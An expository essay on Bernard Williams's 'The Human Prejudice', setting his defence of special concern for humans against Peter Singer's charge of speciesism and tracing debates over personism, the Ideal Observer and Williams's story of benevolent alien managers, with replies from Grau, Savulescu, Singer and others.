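# Bernard Williams's "The Human Prejudice": the benevolent aliens and the charge of speciesism

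## The charge of speciesism and Williams's starting point

In his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams defends the common moral habit of giving human beings special concern because they are human. Many philosophers who write about animals call this habit speciesism and consider it a prejudice like racism or sexism. Williams disagrees, arguing that "it's a human being" can be a good moral reason on its own. He ironically calls treating it as one "the human prejudice." He closes with a story about benevolent aliens who arrive to manage human affairs, and asks readers which side they are on.

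Williams (1929–2003) was a leading moral philosopher of the late twentieth century and held chairs at Berkeley and Oxford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. He was especially hostile to utilitarianism, the theory that acts are right or wrong according to the balance of happiness over unhappiness they produce for everyone they affect.

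Williams's main opponent in the essay is the Australian utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) did more than any other to make speciesism a familiar charge.

### Singer's argument

Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species. Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s and Singer popularised it, according to *Science and Speciesism*. Singer defined it less neutrally, as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. That wording makes speciesism a fault by definition. It leaves open whether ordinary concern for humans as humans is speciesism, and Williams says it is not.

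In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1974) starts from the campaigns of black Americans, women and other groups for equality. He argues that racists and sexists discount a person's interests because of the group the person belongs to, although group membership has no bearing on how much those interests matter to that person. A burn, for example, hurts as much whatever the colour of the skin. Singer's remedy is the principle of equal consideration of interests, which holds that like interests count equally, whoever has them. The principle applies to other species too, because the only requirement for having interests is the capacity to suffer or enjoy things. A pig, unlike a stone, has this capacity, and its pain is no less bad for it because it is a pig.

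Equal consideration allows for different treatment. A dog has no right to vote, and neither does a small child, because neither could use it. The principle still has some startling results. For example, if a human and a pig are both in pain, the pig's pain is worse, and only one dose of painkiller is left, the pig should get it.

The usual defence of human priority appeals to reason, language or intelligence. Singer answers that human beings vary enormously in all of these. A newborn baby reasons less well than a grown dog, as Jeremy Bentham pointed out in 1789, and so do some adults with profound cognitive disabilities. Almost nobody thinks this makes it acceptable to perform painful experiments on them, so their powers of reasoning cannot be what protects them. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. A defender of human priority must then lower the standing of those humans,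 raise that of the animals, or say that being human counts in its own right, as Williams does.

Singer thinks that pain is bad for any creature that feels it, but that death is a greater loss for a creature that can want to go on living. Thomas Nagel, in an essay on Singer for The New York Review of Books, explains that Singer's version of utilitarianism counts the satisfaction of preferences, and that human beings typically have a very strong preference for staying alive. To have that preference, a being needs some idea of itself as lasting through time. Singer and his co-author Helga Kuhse accordingly trace the "greater seriousness" of killing humans to self-awareness, rationality, moral sense and autonomy, or some mixture of them, and they call beings with these powers persons. Singer also endorses the philosopher Michael Tooley's definition of persons as beings "capable of seeing themselves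 as continuing selves".

Not all human beings are persons in this sense. An embryo is not a person, and its potential to become one does not count, because Singer considers only the characteristics a being actually has. Newborns are not persons either. In Singer's view they have no interest in not being killed, and he defends infanticide in some cases of severe disability, though he concedes that the criminal law may need a clear line and that birth is a reasonable place for it. Tooley calls someone with acute senile dementia an "ex-person". Some animals have these powers to a higher degree than some humans do, and may count as persons.

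Writers often use "personism" for the view that moral claims rest on properties such as self-awareness and rationality, which one has to check for each individual. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, a defence of Williams, Grau (2016) gives "criterialism" and "moral individualism" as other labels for much the same approach.

### The burning building

Williams uses a simple case to show how this differs from ordinary thinking. A building is on fire, and rescuers hear that human beings are trapped inside. That is enough for them to send everything they have, without asking what sort of human beings are trapped.

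In most fires a personist would do the same, since most of the people inside will be persons. The two views can lead to different choices when only two occupants remain, a man with advanced dementia and a healthy chimpanzee with some awareness of itself and its future, and there is time to save only one. Most rescuers would save the man, and would find it odd to be asked why. A personist would say that the rescuer ought to decide by comparing what each can suffer and what each stands to lose, rather than by species, and that this comparison may well favor the chimpanzee.

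Singer can soften this by pointing out that the man's family will grieve, and that a fire service that stopped to assess the mental powers of its casualties would save fewer lives overall. Nagel notes that Singer favours firm general rules in many areas of life for this kind of reason. But these considerations concern the side effects of rescuing one occupant or the other, and they would weaken if the man had no family and nobody ever found out. The ordinary rescuer was not relying on them, because "There's a man in there" was reason enough.

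### From lecture to reprint

Williams first set out his position on speciesism in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He wrote that some people regard the attitude in favour of humanity as our ultimate prejudice. He replied, in a line that Grau quotes, that it is "more revealingly called 'humanism,' and it is not a prejudice". "The Human Prejudice" later expanded on that remark, and it opens by discussing what the word "humanism" has meant.

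The essay began as a lecture, which Princeton University (2002) announced for 15 October 2002 as part of a public series, less than a year before Williams died. Singer held his chair at Princeton's Center for Human Values, and Williams wondered aloud what Singer made of the name, which Williams thought should sound to him "rather like a Center for Aryan Values". Williams also spoke under the same title at the University of Oregon. In his summary of that talk, he traced his opponents' view to "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

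"The Human Prejudice" circulated after Williams's death in 2003 and was published in 2006 in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, a collection of his papers. In 2009 Jeffrey Schaler reprinted it in *Peter Singer Under Fire*, a volume in which Singer replies to his critics. A review of that volume in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Williams's chapter as a challenge to the claim that preferring humans is no more defensible than racism or sexism. Singer's reply and the others came too late for Williams to answer, so the defence has fallen to sympathisers such as Grau.

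### What Williams does not defend

Williams denies that the essay defends the way people treat animals, although some readers have taken it that way. He holds that concern for animals is already part of a human outlook, and he cites the dictionary definition of "humane", which covers tenderness towards "human beings and the lower animals". He thinks people have good reason to extend their sympathies to animals. He also grants that the opponents of speciesism "quite often have a point about particular policies", although he thinks they condemn those policies within the wrong framework. He does not say which policies he means.

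One can fairly ask how much this concession meant to Williams. In his memoir *Bernard Williams*, Jeff McMahan, whose doctorate Williams supervised, recalls that Williams was always disparaging about vegetarians and animal activists. McMahan had assumed for years that Williams had good arguments for this attitude. When a friend sent him the text of the lecture, he assumed it contained them, and found it "a profound disappointment". The memoir is good evidence about Williams's attitudes, but it does not show that the essay makes a case for eating meat. Williams asks in the essay what language, culture and technology could possibly have to do with eating other animals and not humans, and finds no good answer. Grau defends Williams while accepting the moral arguments for vegetarianism and calling those against factory farming "utterly convincing". Williams's position therefore does not commit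 anyone to the practices McMahan objects to.

Williams also keeps his distance from the traditional rules that go under the name of the sanctity of human life. Here he takes up an argument that Singer discusses:

- All human beings have a right to life.
- Human embryos are human beings.
- So human embryos have a right to life.

Opponents of abortion accept both premises. Singer rejects the first, because he thinks only persons have the right in question. Williams points out that most moderate supporters of abortion rights instead reject the second. They agree that the embryo is of human origin but deny that it is yet a human being, just as a cow's embryo is not yet a cow. Williams cites the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who told an anti-abortion campaigner that a man promised a chicken dinner would have grounds to complain if he were served an omelette of fertilised eggs. So one can think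 that being human matters a great deal morally and still permit abortion and embryo research. Williams thinks Singer overlooks this position because he is focused on religious conservatives. They and Singer agree that if abortion is acceptable then so is infanticide, which the conservatives treat as an objection to abortion and Singer treats as a reason to accept infanticide.

### No absolute importance

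Williams argues from the premise that there is no such thing as what he calls absolute importance, meaning importance from the point of view of the universe and not to anyone in particular. He approaches this premise through the Renaissance, when a line of writers beginning with Petrarch celebrated the dignity of man as the most perfect being in creation. Luther, a little later, saw man as hideously fallen and unable to rescue himself. Williams remarks that Luther's cosmos may not be looking at human beings with much admiration, "but it is certainly looking at them". Both views assume that the human condition has a definite measure of importance in the scheme of things.

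Few people now believe outright that the cosmos revolves around them, but someone can give up that belief and still assume that there is a cosmic scale of importance on which humans rank. Williams suspects Bertrand Russell of this. In *A Free Man's Worship* Russell dwelt on the tininess of the earth, the brevity of human life and the pitiless expanses of space, and many readers have come away from such passages feeling that human activities are absurd. Williams thinks this reaction is muddled, because people who feel crushed by the size of the universe suppose that human activities have failed a test of cosmic significance, and no such test exists. On his view, Russell's gloom rests on the same error as Petrarch's pride. He prefers Nietzsche's fable, in which clever creatures on a planet in some corner of the universe invented knowledge, then they died, their star went out, and it was as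 though nothing had happened.

Even if nothing matters to the universe, things can still matter to someone. Williams finds it unsurprising that human beings and their activities matter to human beings, since human beings are the ones asking the question. He allows that other intelligent creatures might one day have a view of us that we could respect, and he returns to them in the story of the aliens. He also finds it unsurprising that the values humans hold sometimes refer to humanity itself. People use "human rights", for instance, to mean rights that someone has because they are human.

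This lets Williams answer a common accusation, that anyone who puts human beings first must secretly believe they are more important in an absolute sense. He calls this "simply a mistake". Putting them first may only express that human beings "are more important to us". Similarly, a mother who runs past other children to reach her own isn't claiming that her child is more important than the others in an absolute sense.

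Williams diagnoses the belief in absolute importance more than he proves it false. He describes the idea as "firmly dead or at least well on the way out", then reasons about what follows if we give it up. He gives little reason for someone who believes that God made man in his image to change their mind, or for philosophers who think that some things are valuable whether or not anyone values them. Grau thinks that several critics have misread the essay because they do not share, or do not notice, Williams's background assumptions. Singer, however, is not an obvious target. He likes the phrase "the point of view of the universe", which he takes from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, but Nagel stresses that Singer means it as a metaphor for the human capacity for impartial concern. Defenders of personism have also replied that their view needs no cosmic viewpoint.

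The premise also supports Williams's own side less than it may seem to. It answers the charge that people who favour human beings are making an inflated claim about the universe, but a white racist could also say that white people are more important to him and disclaim any opinion about the universe. Williams himself states this difficulty. The critics' better objection is that people who favour humans are claiming too little, because they have given no reason beyond "she's one of us", and racists and sexists have said the same of a narrower "us".

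## Why Williams denies that favouring humans is a prejudice

### The comparison with racism

Williams answers this objection by describing how racism and sexism have worked in practice. Few racists or sexists, he writes in *The Human Prejudice*, have thought that "he's black" or "she's a woman" was a reason in itself. For as long as they could, they simply discriminated, and their like-minded companions never asked them why. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, imagines a racist of this kind, a white man named Buck who favours white people without ever having thought about anyone's moral status, and presumes that many real racists are like him. Eventually racists and sexists had to justify themselves to the people they excluded, to outsiders or to themselves. Mentioning race or sex was no longer enough, so they claimed that black people and women were intellectually and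 morally weak. Williams grants that such claims were roughly "of the right shape to be reasons", since weakness of mind might bear on who should get a job or a vote, but he holds that they were false and served to hold up the system.

Concern for human beings seems to work differently. People profess it openly, for instance when they appeal to human rights, and they don't usually back up "it's a human being" with a further claim about what humans can do. Williams thinks anyone who tried would get into difficulty. To justify insecticides by human superiority, for example, they would have to say that it is simply better for humans to flourish than for insects to, and insects would rank very high if the test were spectacular evolution.

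Williams concludes that the human prejudice, if it is one, is "structurally different" from racism and sexism, but not that it is innocent. A critic could reply, as Williams himself mentions, that a preference nobody can support with reasons is an especially deep prejudice, and that people profess it so readily because the only ones who challenge it are a few human reformers.

Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, attacked the essay at length in a 2010 paper on what humans would owe to enhanced beings. He considers it the most sophisticated defence of the ordinary view, but he thinks the structural difference between racism and favouring humans is accidental. In passages that Grau quotes, he points out that racists could have stopped at "because he's white", and that people who favour humans could have offered bad rationalisations (as many have), such as that humans have souls. Grau replies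 that Williams was describing how these attitudes have mostly functioned, and that a contingent fact about people can still be a deep one.

Grau seems right about what Williams meant, but Savulescu's imaginary racist still matters. Suppose an employer says that he hires only white people because they are white, makes no claim about their ability and gives no further reason. His attitude has much the same structure as the human prejudice, and it is no better than ordinary racism. So if concern for humans as humans is acceptable, that can't be because people profess it openly without giving a further reason.

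On Singer's account of what is wrong with racism, racists' false claims about ability also matter less than Williams's contrast suggests. In a passage that Bonnie Steinbock quotes in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Singer insists that the claim to equality does not depend on intelligence, moral capacity or physical strength. He calls equality "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". On this view, racists would have been wrong even if those claims had been true, because a difference in ability does not justify giving someone's interests less consideration.

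Williams also contrasts favouring humans with racism and sexism in a way that does not depend on what racists happened to say. He argues that oppressed groups come of age when they speak for themselves instead of through sympathetic members of the group that oppresses them. Animals will never do this, so humans will always act as their trustees, and how we should treat them is "the only question there could be" about our relations with them. A white man who thinks that the only question about women or people of colour is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves.

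This is a real difference, and Grau complains that Savulescu passes over it. But it concerns who can take part in the argument, which doesn't settle how much weight anyone's interests should get. Newborn babies can't take part either, so for now the only question about them is how other people should treat them, yet hardly anyone infers that their pain counts for less.

Another defence is to deny that favouring humans needs a reason. *Slandering Speciesism* argues that the popularity of speciesism justifies presuming it true until someone produces a sound objection, and that the lack of an articulated justification is not such an objection. But racism has also been popular, so popularity is weak evidence here. Hettinger, in the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, asks: if partiality is a departure from equality, doesn't it always need justification?

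### Is species membership arbitrary?

Savulescu's other main objection is that being human is not the kind of fact that matters morally. He says it consists in being able to interbreed with certain creatures or having a certain chromosomal structure, and that neither has moral significance in itself, whereas consciousness and rationality do. He writes that "Personism is not an arbitrary club," and Grau counts at least six places where Savulescu repeats the charge of arbitrariness.

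Grau replies that Savulescu has the wrong concept of a human being. People recognised one another as human beings long before anyone knew about chromosomes, and the concept they used then and still use does not depend on genetic theory. Grau takes this point from the philosophers Raimond Gaita and Cora Diamond, who hold that the idea of a human being develops from the ways people respond to one another. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and according to Grau, she too denies that Williams had a simple biological concept in mind.

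Savulescu asks us to suppose we discover that half the people around us are made of silicon, not carbon. He expects that we wouldn't much mind, and infers that species membership never mattered to us. Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind, but concludes that we would go on counting our silicon neighbours as human beings. The philosopher Timothy Chappell, discussing a similar case, says instead that we would have accepted a second species as moral persons. A defender of Williams can accept either description because, as *Slandering Speciesism* points out, people have thought that being human is sufficient for having our moral status, but not that it is necessary. They can easily imagine the aliens in a *Star Wars* cantina as their moral equals.

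The philosopher Travis Timmerman devised two cases that make it even harder to say who counts as human. Anomaly is the child of human parents, but a mutation has changed her DNA so much that she could never have children with a human. She looks like any other baby, but her mental powers will never exceed those of an average dog. Irene is a woman with similar cognitive abilities and entirely human DNA, but a wicked scientist has given her a drug that makes her look exactly like a dog. Anomaly is not human if DNA decides the matter, and Irene is not if observable characteristics do. Timmerman expects these cases to lead people who think that all humans have a higher moral status to abandon that belief, because neither Anomaly nor Irene seems to matter any less than other people do.

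Jaquet, who opposes speciesism, thinks most of them would instead insist that Anomaly and Irene are both obviously human, and that any scientific definition that excludes one of them fails to capture the ordinary notion. He adds that they may be entitled to say so without having a definition of their own, just as someone can reasonably think that free will matters even though every analysis of it so far has failed.

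So Savulescu is probably wrong about what people have in mind when they say "it's a human being", but that does not make what they have in mind morally relevant. "White" was never a genetic concept in everyday use either, and it carried attitudes and evaluations. Grau's reply also fits Williams's text less well than one would expect. Grau says that the everyday concept of a human being has evaluation built into it, whereas Williams says that "human being" means an animal of a particular species, and later denies that it is an ethical concept at all. For Williams, the ethical concept is loyalty to one's species, or identity with it, and he explains it through the story of the aliens.

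### Why self-awareness and not humanity?

Williams also asks the personists for a reason in return. They say that properties such as self-awareness and rationality are morally relevant to killing and that being human is not. He asks why these "fancy properties" count when being human doesn't.

Williams asks why capacities such as reasoning and self-awareness should be morally relevant if being human is not. One answer is that we value these capacities. We encourage people to develop them, resent it when something frustrates them, and couldn't have values at all without them. Williams calls this a "fine answer", but not to his question, because people also value human beings as such and draw a line around them when deciding what they may do. If valuing self-awareness is enough to make it morally relevant, then valuing humanity is enough to make being human relevant too.

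The personist could say instead that the world is better for containing self-aware, rational beings, whether or not anyone values them. Williams thinks this brings back the idea of absolute importance and adds the flattering idea that the properties most of us happen to have "are being cheered on by the universe".

Savulescu disputes the claim that people value humanity as such. He thinks they really care about the characteristics that make someone a person, and that their behaviour proves it, since they disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state. According to Hettinger's notes, rescuers at the burning building would likewise not mobilise everything they had if they heard that the human being inside was in such a state.

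Grau doubts that removing a feeding tube shows that nobody values the patient's life. He also points to practices that concern for rationality can't easily explain. The most striking, which he borrows from Diamond, is that we don't eat our dead, even though a corpse has no self-awareness to respect. McMahan, who sides with the personists here, admits that such practices are hard to justify on his view. For him the question is whether this is a reason to doubt his view or to doubt the practices. Both sides can evidently find practices that fit their views. People seem to care both about what an individual can think and feel and about whether the individual is human, which is roughly what Williams needs at this point.

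Williams's argument gives the human prejudice and personism equal standing, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer the human prejudice. Hettinger observes that when humans judge themselves no more important than other animals, they also judge from a human point of view. Someone can care about suffering and self-awareness wherever they occur, and not about species, without claiming that the universe supports these values. Grau accepts this and says that Williams would have no real argument with such a person beyond pointing out that their values have no firmer foundation than his own.

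Hettinger also thinks that Williams gives up too quickly on reasons like culture. Williams says that praising culture just expresses the human prejudice again. But someone who values complex culture can apply the same standard to animals, and rank those that have some culture above those that have none, so the standard is not just another way of saying "because they're human", whatever else is wrong with it.

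### Does pain give everyone a reason?

Savulescu thinks that Williams has left out a possibility. In his view, pain is bad, and its badness gives people a reason to relieve it, whether or not they care about it. This doesn't depend on what humans happen to value or on a "supernatural entity or cosmic order".

Williams can't accept this because he holds, as he argues elsewhere, that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from the motivations that person already has. Philosophers call such reasons internal. Williams denies that there are any external reasons, which would apply to people whatever their motivations. In Walker's interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer places Kant, Sidgwick and Derek Parfit among those who believe in objective reasons for action, and David Hume, A. J. Ayer and John Mackie among their opponents.

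Savulescu thinks the internal view has absurd results. If parents did not care about their children, he writes, they would have no reason to, and the same would be true of caring about God, your mother or yourself. Grau objects that this caricatures Williams, for whom a person's motivations include loyalties, projects, emotional patterns and habits of evaluation as well as present desires. Deliberation and imagination can change what a person wants. Suppose a father feels nothing for his son but hates the way his own father neglected him. Thinking honestly about that might bring him to care, so on Williams's view he already has a reason to. If no deliberation could bring another father to care, Williams has to say that this father has no reason to, which many people will find hard to believe.

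The dispute about species doesn't require an answer to that larger question. Grau points out that if external reasons exist, there might be one to care about human beings as such, and Savulescu gives no argument that such reasons support the personists' favoured properties but not humanity. The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes a similar complaint against Singer in a passage quoted by BioEdge (2025). When Singer says that "pain is pain", whoever feels it, Kagan asks what the argument is, and doubts that anyone could support the moral importance of sentience except by intuition.

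Still, some intuitions are better starting points than others. Nearly everyone agrees that pain is bad, including Williams, who thinks we have reasons to extend our sympathies to animals. Hettinger proposes treating the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics, which does not seem cosmic. Savulescu has therefore found an alternative to Williams's two answers, at least for anyone who finds external reasons credible.

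The badness of pain supports only part of personism. It explains why we should help a suffering chimpanzee, but not why killing a self-aware being is worse than killing one that lives in the moment, which was the claim Williams had asked about. It is also compatible with partiality, since a person can accept that every pain gives everyone some reason to relieve it and still think that there is more reason to help a fellow human.

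### The Ideal Observer

Singer's answer is utilitarian. In Williams's very rough summary, suffering is what ultimately matters, and persons deserve special attention because they can suffer in special ways. Williams asks whether utilitarians can make sense of our concern with suffering itself, rather than examining this explanation of why persons deserve special attention.

Many utilitarians use the figure of an Ideal Observer, an imagined all-knowing and impartial judge whose reactions are a test of what is good or right. Roderick Firth, who proposed one version in 1952, described the figure as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". In other versions the observer is also benevolent. People feel less compassion for those further from them in place, family, nation, race or species. The observer responds to all suffering equally, and utilitarians think we would feel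 and act better if we did too. Williams remarks that the figure looks a lot like a slimmed-down Christian God. He assumes that utilitarians such as Singer hope to describe it without any cosmic point of view, but he later says that opposition to the human prejudice shares a structure with the old belief in a cosmic scale of importance.

Williams has two problems with the model. One is what it implies we should do. Much of the suffering that the observer sees is inflicted by animals on each other, so it seems that we should be policing nature. Utilitarians usually reply that our time and energy would do more good elsewhere. Williams is not convinced that this is why people reject the idea, which he thinks is "altogether crazy". McMahan disagrees. In a 2010 newspaper article that Grau quotes, he was inclined to conclude that we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.

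Williams considers the other problem more fundamental. He asks what it would be like to feel, even for a few seconds, all the pain that every creature is feeling at that moment, as vividly as our own. He says it would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that guiding our actions by it would lead us to annihilate the planet if we could, along with any other planet with as much suffering.

Singer and Savulescu both reply that this argument works only against negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering counts, not increasing happiness. Singer has never held that view. Suppose the world contains 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. If only suffering counts, there is a reason to end the world, because that would remove the 40 units of suffering and the lost happiness wouldn't count. If happiness counts as well, ending the world would mean a net loss of 20 units.

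If the figures were reversed, the balance would be −20, and an ordinary utilitarian would also have a reason to end the world. Savulescu accepts that this could happen in principle if life were not worth living for all or most. Singer says that only an extreme pessimist would think the actual balance is that bad. He may be right, but the sum has to include all the wild animals that Williams mentioned, and nobody knows the total.

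Grau thinks the reply misses the point. Williams knew that the model comes in several versions and said that he was taking the simplest. On Grau's reading, Williams is complaining that utilitarians have never seriously imagined being such an observer. They picture someone calmly weighing pleasures against pains, but anyone remotely like us would be in such torment that feeling all the world's pleasures as well would be little consolation. Grau draws a comparison with Ivan's challenge in *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Alyosha says he would not create a world of happy people if it required torturing one child to death. Grau concedes that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that exists.

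This doesn't rescue the claim about annihilation. Someone in agony may want everything to stop, but we don't normally take that as a sound judgment on whether other people's lives are worth living. Grau might answer that this is why the observer should have no authority over us. But then a utilitarian can leave out the observer's feelings and keep the calculation. A health minister can work out which of two vaccines would prevent more illness without feeling every patient's fever.

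Grau's answer somewhat weakens the way utilitarians use the model. The model was appealing because the observer was supposed to extend without bias the compassion that everyone has. If feeling compassion for everything would destroy us, and utilitarians rely on arithmetic instead, they need some other justification for the arithmetic. Williams concludes that our inability to care equally about all suffering is not a prejudice but "a condition of our existence and our sanity". Savulescu objects that Singer does try to care about all suffering. Grau replies, correctly, that recognising a duty to care equally is very different from actually doing so, but Singer only needs to assert the duty.

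Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, also argues that critics, including Singer and McMahan, have misunderstood the essay, and she connects it with Williams's wider criticisms of moral theory. The charge of misunderstanding is easy to support against McMahan, who read the essay as a case against vegetarians. It is harder to support against Singer's reply about happiness, because Williams himself described an observer who wants only as little suffering as possible, and he drew the conclusion about annihilating the planet from that description.

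## The benevolent aliens and loyalty to the species

Williams's remark that the only question about animals is how we should treat them depends on the fact that no other creature on this planet can argue with us. At the end of *The Human Prejudice*, he imagines the arrival of creatures from space who are intelligent and technologically advanced, can communicate with us to some extent, and deal with one another by rules they understand. Anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would badly underestimate the problem, ethically and probably prudentially too.

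### Invaders, repulsive neighbours and managers

Hostile aliens, like those in the film *Independence Day*, are an easy case. They want to destroy us, so we defend ourselves. Robert Nozick argued that if we claim a right to eat animals because they are less intelligent than we are, we must grant the same right to aliens who are more intelligent than us by the same margin. Williams isn't convinced, because a meat-eater may be relying on how little animals understand, not on how much less intelligent they are than us. In any case, he thinks it would be crazy to debate the rights of aliens who proposed to eat us. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that he defends "not my right, but myself" against an attacking tiger.

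Visitors who help us in ways we recognise as help are also an easy case, and films tend to make them furry or cute to show that they are friendly. Williams then imagines visitors who are kind but repulsive, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and who would like to live with us, "rather closely". A philosopher may point out that kindness matters morally and looks do not. Williams asks, without answering, whether that settles the matter if nobody can ever forget how disgusting the visitors are, and if they also mean, unaggressively, to make the whole world more disgusting.

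Williams next imagines aliens who would manage us. They are moderately good-looking, extremely benevolent and reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much "species-self-assertion" or cultural autonomy makes a society unstable, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of our cultural peculiarities. At this stage of the example, they don't kill anyone. Williams asks whether the opponents of speciesism would want us to join these aliens on principle, and not just because we would lose a fight.

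The managers' plan covers much more than our speciesism. If people's attachment to their national languages kept causing trouble, for example, the managers could remove that too. But according to Grau, Savulescu reads the plan as removing only our speciesism, and seems to see nothing wrong with that.

### Collaborators and resisters

Williams expects humans to disagree about the alien managers. Collaborators, who he thinks will include the utilitarians, side with the aliens on principle. Resisters organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic or cultural group, such as the Basques of Spain and France, defending its identity against another group that wants to absorb it.

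Basque separatists regard their cause as an ethical one, and the ethical concept involved is loyalty to one's people, or identity with them, rather than "Basque" itself. The resisters are likewise appealing to loyalty to their species. For Williams, the main lesson of the fantasy is that we already have this concept. He thinks it is why people give human beings special consideration and don't apply some other test to individuals one by one. We haven't needed to spell it out, because no other creature can appeal to its own species in reply.

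The story is good evidence that species loyalty is coherent, since anyone would understand the call to "Stand up for human beings." It is weaker evidence that this loyalty motivates rescuers at a burning building. They might be acting on sympathy for anything that can suffer, or assuming that the people inside are persons in Singer's sense.

The story also does not show that the loyalty is justified, since racists can appeal to loyalty too. Williams accepts that people can argue about the merits of any such loyalty. He observes that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and to favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, though he leaves the reason open. Loyalty to humanity looks suspect by that standard now, because humans dominate every other species on earth, and it would become respectable only once the aliens had landed.

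Williams has some respect for these loyalties, which can give people the sense of "a life that has a rich and particular character". He contrasts this with the utilitarian ideal of an "itinerant welfare-worker" who turns the taps of benevolence on and off. But he also warns of the coercive rhetoric, "the lies about differences, and the sheer violence" that often come with group loyalty, and he says that some of these objections apply to the ways we now express loyalty to our species. He offers no rule for telling acceptable forms of this loyalty from unacceptable ones, and he doesn't say how much weight it should carry. Even Grau says it is difficult to decide when being human should count, and for how much, and he does not attempt to do so.

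### From managing humanity to removing it

Williams next asks what the collaborators could say to other humans. They need arguments that humans can follow, but these needn't be peculiar to humans, just as a Basque who favours assimilation needn't use arguments peculiar to Basque culture. So he supposes that they appeal to principles they share with the aliens. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

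1. Collaborators hold that we should decide what to do by principles that humans and aliens share, and not by loyalty to our own side.
2. If humans and aliens are to live together, nothing guarantees that these principles will protect our prejudices and peculiarities, or even require the aliens to tolerate them. The aliens may know from long experience that such tolerance leads to instability and injustice, in which case we should agree to change.
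3. Nothing guarantees that the principles will protect our existence either. The aliens may conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never get better while we are in it.
4. A collaborator who balks at this can't be sure that the reluctance isn't, by the collaborators' own standard, one more self-serving prejudice.

Williams isn't saying that informed and benevolent aliens would necessarily conclude that we should go, or that the collaborators, who believe in universal moral principles, would have to agree if they did. He says only that the collaborators might agree, and that he can't see how they could trust their own reluctance. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

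The argument also depends on the two species living together. Williams points out that humans and aliens could share all the correct moral principles and still be too different to live together. They might do best to agree on a non-aggression pact and keep their distance, and humans could then keep their peculiarities.

The step from giving up our prejudices to giving up our existence is a large one. Most people think they should give up a prejudice once shown that it causes injustice, but they don't infer that incurable bigots should die. Taking that step requires shared principles that weigh a person's life against general improvement, as utilitarianism does but other moral theories may not. Williams also sets a high standard when he asks how the reluctant collaborators could be *sure*, since people can have good grounds for refusing to die without being certain that self-interest hasn't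 influenced their thinking.

### Singer joins the aliens

Singer accepts the conclusion that Williams expected to trouble people. In his 2009 reply, which Grau quotes, he rejects the "tribal instincts" that tell us to back our own country, race or species, right or wrong. The courageous answer, he says, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it fanciful that a fair-minded and far-sighted judge could ever find our removal the only way to avoid "much greater injustice and misery", but he says that if this were so, we should accept it. Grau admires Singer's candour, and doubts that argument will ever fully settle a dispute in which one side sees an absurd result and the other sees a hard truth to face bravely.

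The economist Tyler Cowen put a different version to Singer in an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023). In Cowen's version, the aliens may get rid of us and could be happier on earth than we are. Cowen said he didn't think he knew any utilitarians who would fight on the aliens' side. Singer replied, "Okay, you've just met one," and then described aliens much like Williams's, who are wiser than we are and give full weight to human interests, but find that a better world requires removing us.

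Cowen objected that Singer was making the aliens "a little nicer". Cowen's aliens might not be wise, but they had less stress and depression than humans and would do better with the planet. Singer still sided with them, because their interests would coincide with the universal good.

Williams's aliens are fair-minded judges of humanity, whereas Cowen's are competitors for the earth who win the argument because they would enjoy it more. In 2009 Singer was responding to a case where removing humanity would prevent much greater injustice and misery, but in 2023 he accepted more happiness as reason enough. Suppose humans would get 100 units of happiness from the earth over the rest of its history, and the aliens would get 101, even after subtracting everything we suffered in losing it. Singer's answer puts him on the side of the aliens. It is much easier to accept that humanity should give way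 to prevent a catastrophe than for one extra unit of happiness.

Cowen accused Singer of "selling out your fellow humans" for the sake of an abstraction. Singer said he owed his species no loyalty above the general good. He said that people can support a football team without thinking it deserves to win, but that in this case "there's everything at stake."

Singer was less confident when Cowen asked what the universal good would be if no common measure of happiness applied to both species, and said he would not know what to do. A similar difficulty had come up earlier in the conversation, when he called it an intractable question whether humans should have settled the New World, partly because it is so hard to compare the well-being of bison with that of humans. He also said that people who can't trust their calculations may do better to follow generally accepted rules. A utilitarian who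 met real aliens would therefore have good reason to hesitate, because of doubt about the calculation rather than loyalty to humans.

In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), Cowen had already asked the philosopher William MacAskill which side he would fight on. MacAskill thought humans and aliens equally likely to build the better civilisation. Cowen said he would nevertheless bet 1,000 to 1 on MacAskill fighting for the humans, and took this as a sign that nobody can escape partiality. MacAskill replied that he divides his confidence between an impartial moral view and one that favours humans, so he would give humans some extra weight. But he would not take a gamble with an even chance of saving humanity or wiping out both species.

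Cowen is probably right about what most people would do, but that doesn't show what they ought to do. Most soldiers fight for their own side even when the war is unjust. MacAskill's compromise also differs from loyalty as Williams understands it, because someone who stands by a friend on the grounds that there is a 30 per cent chance that friendship matters shows little loyalty.

### Savulescu's deserters

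Savulescu tries to leave room for resistance. In passages that Grau quotes, he says that self-interest can give people reasons independent of morality. Morality can require someone to die for their country even when they might have most reason to desert. Similarly, he thinks a human could justifiably resist a superior being who tried to kill them for the sake of a better world. Grau replies that Savulescu has changed the subject, because Williams had asked whether someone who believes in universal moral principles could justify resistance by those principles, and Savulescu answers that people may sometimes set morality aside.

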